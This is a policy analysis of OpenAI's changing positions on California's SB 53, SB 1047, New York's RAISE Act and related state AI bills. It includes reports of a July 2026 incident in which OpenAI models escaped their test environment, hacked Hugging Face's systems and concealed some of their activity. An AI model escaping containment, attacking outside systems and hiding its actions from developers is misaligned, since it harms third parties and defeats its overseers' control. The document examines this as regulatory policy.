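SB 53 already requires a large developer's framework to cover unreleased models, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor a model's behavior during training. Its security requirement also mainly addresses people stealing or tampering with a model, whereas OpenAI was worried about the model itself escaping.

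OpenAI's first proposed amendment would have covered only conduct that threatened both a third party's security controls and its confidential information, so a model that took over an outside computer without touching private data might not have counted. In the passages the press quoted, OpenAI did not ask for developers to tell the state what their monitoring found. A company could have kept the results to itself unless an incident met SB 53's existing definition.

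### Did the Hugging Face incident fall outside SB 53?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. State officials said that SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

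Snow was clearly right about three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident, because those three require injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody reported either.

The fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, is harder to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, reported that the models had concealed some of their activity. The incident began in an evaluation, but SB 53 exempts deception in an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive, so the exception probably doesn't apply. Pho describes the law more narrowly, as covering only incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

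The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but SB 53 doesn't define how large an increase is material. The Office of Emergency Services could reasonably decide that a break-in at one company, which hurt nobody, didn't demonstrate such an increase. One could also argue that it did, because SB 53 lists evading a developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and these models had done both.

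Legislators may not have realised there was anything to argue about. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised reportable incidents as those that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. When Pho asked again, a spokesperson for the office said the law wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but doesn't settle whether the law covered this one.

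The office that receives the reports has decided that SB 53 didn't apply to OpenAI's incident, so the gap exists in practice. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, and Pho reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. New York copied the four categories into the RAISE Act and will have the same gap from January 2027, unless its new office uses its power to require more reports.

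Legislators created the gap in the summer of 2025, when they limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote at the time that they had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. Wiener now says SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right, since that bill did not require anyone to be hurt. But it required a report only if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that too.

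Without a report to the state, the public depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity. It had detected irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Calvin said the investigators "did a good job", but that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

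Bonta may find out more through a formal investigation, which he had announced by early September. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models, but mentions neither SB 53 nor the Midas Project's complaint. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it had notified the affected organisations and looked forward to providing information.

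If Bonta does use SB 53, he is more likely to rely on OpenAI's framework than on the reporting rule. The framework row that the Midas Project and OpenAI argued over in February covers the risk of models getting past controls such as monitoring and sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems). Five months later, OpenAI models other than GPT-5.3-Codex did roughly that. This doesn't show that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but whether OpenAI had the misalignment safeguards in place by July is an obvious question for Bonta. The outside investigators had agreed not to pursue it.

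### Written notice to the victims

On 9 September, Chris Lehane went further than the August post. He wrote that developers should have to give "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model under development or evaluation gets around another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information.

This covers more than the August definition, because an attack on protected systems would count even if the model touched no confidential information. It also adds a duty to disclose the incident, but only to the victim. Lehane left reports to government to federal law, and said OpenAI was still working out which incidents those reports should include. If California had adopted both of OpenAI's ideas before July, OpenAI would have had to monitor its models and notify Hugging Face, but not the Office of Emergency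 Services or the public.

Lehane introduced the notice with the words "As we advocated in California". The parts of the August post quoted in the press don't include such a request, so OpenAI may have raised it with legislators privately.

On 3 August, 18 days before OpenAI published its request for mandatory disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

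### Four more California bills

In the same post, OpenAI endorsed four other California bills, all of which the Legislature had already passed.

| Bill | What it does | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping that apply from 2029 | Signed by the deadline of 30 September 2026 |
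| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | Signed 10 September 2026 |
| AB 1864 | Requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or the equipment for it, to follow federal screening standards | Probably law, but unconfirmed |

The dates come from the law firm WilmerHale's review of the session, published on Mondaq. AB 1864 isn't among the three AI and privacy bills that the review lists as vetoed by Newsom, and a bill he neither signed nor vetoed would have become law anyway. But AB 1864 is about biological security, so the firm might have left it out even if he vetoed it.

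Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, without saying which, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The endorsements came too late to make much difference. The Legislature had finished its work on 31 August, so OpenAI could influence only Newsom's decision, and he signed SB 813 on the day of the endorsements and SB 1119 the next day.

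None of the four changes SB 53. The two auditing laws cover who may assess AI systems and how, and as Lehane and WilmerHale describe them, they don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. They could make it easier for California to add that requirement later, because qualified auditors would already exist. OpenAI would still rather have Congress require the assessments. Lehane wrote that federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and access to highly sensitive information.

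OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119 is the boldest of the four because the bill lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue over violations. WilmerHale noted that the other bills it reviewed leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. SB 53 does the same, except for its whistleblower protections.

### Objections to the August request

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, argued that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him as saying that staff, technology and internal policies all cost money and slow development, which hurts newer companies more. OpenAI's own account supports him on the cost, since the company said that tightening security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Lehane had warned Newsom of the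 same effect in 2025.

The objection is right in principle but doesn't fit SB 53 well. If the new duties fell only on large frontier developers, startups would be below the revenue threshold and pay nothing. OpenAI did not specify that limit in the passages the press quoted, but in September Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to small developers. Companies just above the threshold would have the most to fear, because they would bear much the same engineering costs as OpenAI with far less money. Kimura accepted that the protections might also be necessary.

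Others thought OpenAI's timing was too convenient. According to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave a cynical reading in which OpenAI advertises that its unreleased models are frighteningly good at hacking, then takes credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in the Guardian that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

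OpenAI had something to gain from looking responsible a month after its models had hacked another company. But it had also slowed its own work, pausing some training of its newest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run of that training on hold. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If that is right, even a purely self-interested OpenAI had reason to want a rule that bound its competitors too. Whether the amendments were good matters more than OpenAI's motive, and Calvin, who has often criticised the company, welcomed them. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

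The request also came only ten days before the session ended. California's constitution normally requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote, so legislators had about a week to draft an amendment and attach it to a bill. Politico, which The Next Web cited, doubted that OpenAI could get the changes through in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's answered Politico's questions. If OpenAI had wanted the amendments that year, it could have asked in late July, when it disclosed the incident, or sent someone to argue for them at the hearing on 10 August.

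The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. Lehane partly answered this in September, writing that the company had expanded monitoring during training and evaluations that involve tools, and had isolated its research systems more strictly. OpenAI was therefore already doing some of what it had asked California to require. This makes the request look more sincere, but the law would also have required fewer changes from OpenAI than from a competitor that hadn't started.

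### Did California amend SB 53?

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have amended SB 53 or introduced a bill to do so. WilmerHale's review of the 2026 session lists no such bill.

In early September, Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, and to let third parties verify that they had. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, says the agreement would not replace state law, but does not mention any change to SB 53. Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, CBS News reported.

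When Pho asked about the gap, Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations by January 2027, but its review is about which models and developers the law covers, not which incidents they must report. Legislators would therefore have to take up OpenAI's request themselves. They can do so in the session that begins in December 2026, and Newsom's successor, who takes office in January 2027, would decide whether to sign any bill they pass.

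## How do OpenAI's positions on the three bills compare?

OpenAI wanted a federal standard for frontier models in 2024 and still did in late 2026, but its view of what states should do in the meantime changed a great deal. Jason Kwon, writing for OpenAI against SB 1047, wanted states to leave frontier safety alone. Two years later, Chris Lehane urged them to "raise the bar".

Between them, Kwon and Lehane relied on six main arguments.

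| Argument | Letter on SB 1047, August 2024 | Letter to Newsom, August 2025 | RAISE Act statement, December 2025 | Posts of July and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal primacy | Made: Washington should regulate frontier models | Softened: the EU code would do as well as a federal agreement | Made: a federal standard "remains the best way" | Made: state laws should lead to a federal one |
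| National security expertise | Made, against any state regulation of frontier models | Made, for exempting companies that work with better-equipped bodies | Absent | Softened: states should not test models or manage major security risks |
| Patchwork | Made | Softened to "duplication and inconsistencies" | Softened: two similar laws are progress | Made in July, softened in September |
| Loss of talent | Made: engineers and founders would leave California | Softened: liability might push small developers out | Absent | Dropped as an objection to state law |
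| Burden on small developers | Absent | Made | Absent | Made |
| Competition with China | Made | Made at greatest length | Absent | Dropped: neither post names China |
| Role left to states | Bias in hiring, deepfakes, infrastructure | Frontier rules that a company can satisfy by signing up elsewhere | Two similar frontier laws | Frameworks, incident reports and audits, until Congress acts |

The press quoted only one sentence of Lehane's December statement, so the absence of an argument from that quote means little. Omissions from the longer texts are more informative.

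The argument about the burden on small developers would have fitted SB 1047 best, because that bill had no revenue threshold and covered some companies that only fine-tuned a large model. Kwon did not use it. Lehane raised it a year later, when SB 53's heavier duties already applied only to companies with revenue above $100 million. In September 2026 he used it to define whom a federal law should cover, which is a more sensible use.

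OpenAI has kept its national security argument more consistently than its others, but now uses it to support a much weaker claim. Kwon used it to oppose any state regulation of frontier models, whereas Lehane's 2026 version gives no reason to oppose any of the three state laws.

OpenAI's argument about competition changed the most. In 2024 Kwon argued that a federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, and in 2025 Lehane argued that Chinese companies would gain if inconsistent state rules burdened American ones. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that "strong safeguards are not a concession against innovation", because a country can't lead in a technology that its people don't trust enough to adopt. He was still worried about Chinese models. The Next Web reported that in August he warned of attacks by open-source models, many of them Chinese, that are only months behind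 the leading ones. But he also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause.

### What stayed the same?

OpenAI's preference for federal rules is weakest in the August 2025 letter, where Lehane offered Newsom a European alternative, probably because he was writing to a governor. In a LinkedIn post the same year, he wrote about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws that "we support the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress on how to achieve it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, thinks the post strongly suggested that OpenAI favoured the moratorium. Lehane did not go that far, since he endorsed the aim and left the method to Congress, but he plainly did not object to the moratorium.

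OpenAI's views on what a federal standard should contain varied much more. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to senators that the government license companies developing large language models. He has since backed away from this, according to Lapowsky in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. In 2024 Kwon relied on voluntary commitments and on bills that would not have required anyone to test a model. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for a voluntary programme with preemption. Meyer (2025), reporting that request in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, remarked that Altman had begged for regulation many times but that "times have changed". In September 2026 Lehane wanted mandatory rules, including shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

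OpenAI has therefore been consistent about who should regulate AI, but not about how strict the rules should be. Lehane obscured the inconsistency in May 2026, when he told Politico that matching state laws would "create the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". Those laws are milder than the licensing Altman suggested in 2023 but stricter than the voluntary programme Lehane proposed in 2025.

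### How far did the role of states grow?

Kwon left some side issues to the states. In his 2025 letter, Lehane accepted frontier rules in California if companies could satisfy them by signing a separate agreement. That December he approved of two states having such rules, and by July 2026 he counted independent audits among the core elements states should adopt.

OpenAI now sees a larger role for states, but still considers it temporary. Kwon had set no end date for state laws on deepfakes or hiring, whereas the federal law proposed in OpenAI's June blueprint would displace most of the state rules Lehane now praises.

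Engadget called OpenAI's August 2026 request to toughen SB 53 "a surprising 180", and Forlini described a 180-degree change in the company's regulatory strategy. That is a fair description of how OpenAI treats state legislatures, but it is misleading about the company's goal, which is still a single federal regime.

### How does OpenAI explain the change?

OpenAI does not appear to have published an explanation of why it welcomed SB 53 and the RAISE Act after opposing SB 1047. Its staff have given partial reasons, mostly about strategy.

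Lehane gave his fullest account in a Politico interview in May 2026. His reasons were that the big states were going to regulate anyway and that government involvement would reassure the public. Neither reason implies that OpenAI had come to think the risks were greater.

A month earlier, when OpenAI was defending its support for SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield, a spokesperson speaking to Fortune cited the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. "Collaboration" may describe the lobbying accurately, but "to pass" overstates OpenAI's role, because the company did not publicly support either bill before the governor signed it.

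Lehane first said in September 2026 that OpenAI had changed its mind about the substance. He wrote that the company, "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities", was supporting some bills that it had earlier declined to endorse. He was referring to the four California bills he endorsed that day, and did not give this as the reason for supporting SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

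A change of personnel doesn't explain much either. Lapowsky reports that by August 2024 Lehane had replaced Anna Makanju, whom officials remembered as more conciliatory, as head of global policy. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the job. He then signed both the 2025 letter and the 2026 posts, so the biggest shift happened under him.

### Did the bills become lighter?

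Differences between the bills explain a good deal of OpenAI's positions in 2025. SB 53 left out SB 1047's release ban and its exposure to damages, and New York dropped its own release ban before OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the RAISE Act. Some safety advocates thought the New York amendments had considerably weakened the act, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

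Kwon had objected mainly to a state imposing SB 1047's duties, not to how heavy they were. In August 2025, SB 53 was already far milder than SB 1047, but OpenAI asked for an exemption instead of supporting it, which suggests that lighter duties alone were not enough.

The explanation doesn't fit Illinois. SB 315 is stricter than SB 53 because it requires yearly audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine considered its most significant difference from the other two laws. OpenAI endorsed it anyway while it was still a bill, and three months later asked California to make SB 53 stricter too.

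OpenAI has accepted more and more duties to document, report and let outsiders check its work, but it has not backed a state frontier law that would make it pay the victims of a catastrophe. In April 2026 it still supported SB 3444, though it disowned the bill's liability shield the next month.

OpenAI has, however, accepted a reasonableness standard in a state chatbot bill, at least for harms to individual users. Adam's Law, which appears to be the SB 1119 that Lehane endorsed, makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including content that encourages self-harm. Forlini's sources described tense negotiations over the bill, and OpenAI's Ann O'Leary then said the company was "happy to support" it. OpenAI's objection to the reasonableness standard in SB 1047 therefore looks less like a principle and more like a judgement about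 how much it might have to pay.

### Did a matching second state remove the patchwork objection?

Lehane welcomed the RAISE Act for its consistency with SB 53 rather than for its contents. He praised Hochul on LinkedIn for harmonising the laws and wrote that regulating AI is "a game of chess, not checkers", Lapowsky reports. Tech:NYC welcomed the act for much the same reason.

This explanation fits December 2025 well but the dates on either side poorly. OpenAI accepted SB 53 in September, when California was the only state with such a law and the risk of a patchwork was undiminished. In May 2026 it endorsed an Illinois bill that differed from the existing laws by adding audits. A company that cared mainly about uniformity would have asked Illinois to copy those laws, as Nathan Calvin of Encode expected OpenAI to do. In August OpenAI asked California alone to require monitoring of models in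 training. Until other states copied it, that amendment would have made California's law differ further from the other two.

MultiState found nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms across the three bills, apart from the Illinois audits, and a company that passes an audit in Illinois can use the results everywhere. It is therefore reasonable to argue that small differences don't matter as long as the laws share a structure. If so, Kwon overstated the patchwork objection in 2024, when two or three similar laws were already a possible outcome that he didn't consider.

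Once OpenAI could not stop the state laws, it wanted them to match and lobbied for that, so it's also odd to treat the matching as an outside event that changed its mind. Schweikert (2026) wrote in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

OpenAI took these positions before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in can't be the general explanation for them. The company welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, endorsed SB 315 soon after its sponsors announced it on 13 May 2026, and published its blueprint for mandatory federal rules on 2 June.

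OpenAI detected irregularities as early as May, so someone at the company may have had earlier warning. But nobody there has connected this with the Illinois endorsement, and it could not explain what happened in December.

The July incident explains the August request very well. OpenAI asked for rules against almost exactly what its models had just done, and it had shown no public interest in amending SB 53 before. Lehane's change in tone is further evidence. He warned states about "policy creep" on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and called on them to "raise the bar" eight weeks later. Few other events in between were as directly relevant.

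In September, Lehane gave a broader explanation that did not mention Hugging Face. He cited the abilities of OpenAI's new Astra model, early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist. Unlike a single incident, growing capabilities could have influenced OpenAI before July, because the company had begun treating a model as High in cybersecurity in February. This may have made audits easier to accept in May, but that is a guess, because Lehane gave no such reason when he explained the Illinois strategy to Politico that month.

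### Did support serve OpenAI's interests?

According to Politico, the laws Lehane favoured would give OpenAI a stable legal framework with "relatively few regulatory teeth". Lehane was fairly open about the politics. He told Axios (2026) in May that AI companies could be crushed by bad politics if they did not share the wealth they create. He was talking about public money rather than safety law, but he made a similar point to Politico about public confidence. In April, he said OpenAI was promoting its economic proposals in the states because they had a better chance there, especially in an election year (Axios, *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, 2026).

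In September, OpenAI also hired a Republican policy veteran to run state policy across the Southeast and a specialist to lead on state cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). The company would have less reason to make these hires if it expected Congress to settle the matter soon.

Self-interest alone can't explain a change in OpenAI's position, though, because the company had commercial interests in 2024 as well. The most likely reason a different position came to serve those interests is the one Lehane named, that the states were going to regulate anyway. After the Senate voted down the moratorium and Newsom signed SB 53 without the exemption OpenAI wanted, opposing state laws outright was unlikely to succeed, but helping to write them had a good chance. This explanation fits OpenAI's acceptance of SB 53, its welcome for the RAISE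 Act and its May endorsement in Illinois, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to have changed their mind about risk.

Self-interest explains less well why OpenAI accepted audits. The public criticism over SB 3444 may have made OpenAI want a bill it could be seen to support, and a rule that binds every large developer puts a company at less of a disadvantage than one it adopts alone. But if self-interest can explain asking for an exemption, accepting audits and requesting stricter rules, it doesn't predict much.

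Stan proposed a more specific version. She argued that OpenAI's support for state laws, its wish for federal rules and the super PAC's campaign against state laws are consistent because the common concern is "who holds the pen", meaning who writes the law. This describes OpenAI's work on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Adam's Law quite well, since its staff tried to shape all three. The September endorsements fit less well because they came too late for OpenAI to change the text of the four bills, though for the same reason OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them.

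Stan's argument also relies on Greg Brockman's donations, which he made personally. The super PAC, Leading the Future, has a closer link to OpenAI's policy staff. Lapowsky reports that its founders created it with Lehane's input and modelled it on a cryptocurrency PAC he had helped set up, and she cites The Information for the claim that he advises it informally. OpenAI referred her questions to the PAC, which did not reply. If the report is right, Lehane, who praised the RAISE Act in December, was also informally advising a group that was attacking its author. That wouldn't make the group's spending OpenAI's, but it would make it harder to believe that the company's top lobbyist had fully accepted state regulation.

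Former staff have been the most sceptical. One told Lapowsky that the policy team during the SB 1047 fight was "like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported". Miles Brundage suspected in 2025 that OpenAI talked about federal leadership mainly to reduce the number of state bills. His suspicion fits the March 2025 proposal and the August letter, but it fits 2026 much less well, because OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and four more California bills that year. He could still be right in the long run, since the kind of federal law OpenAI wants would displace most of the state frontier rules it now supports.
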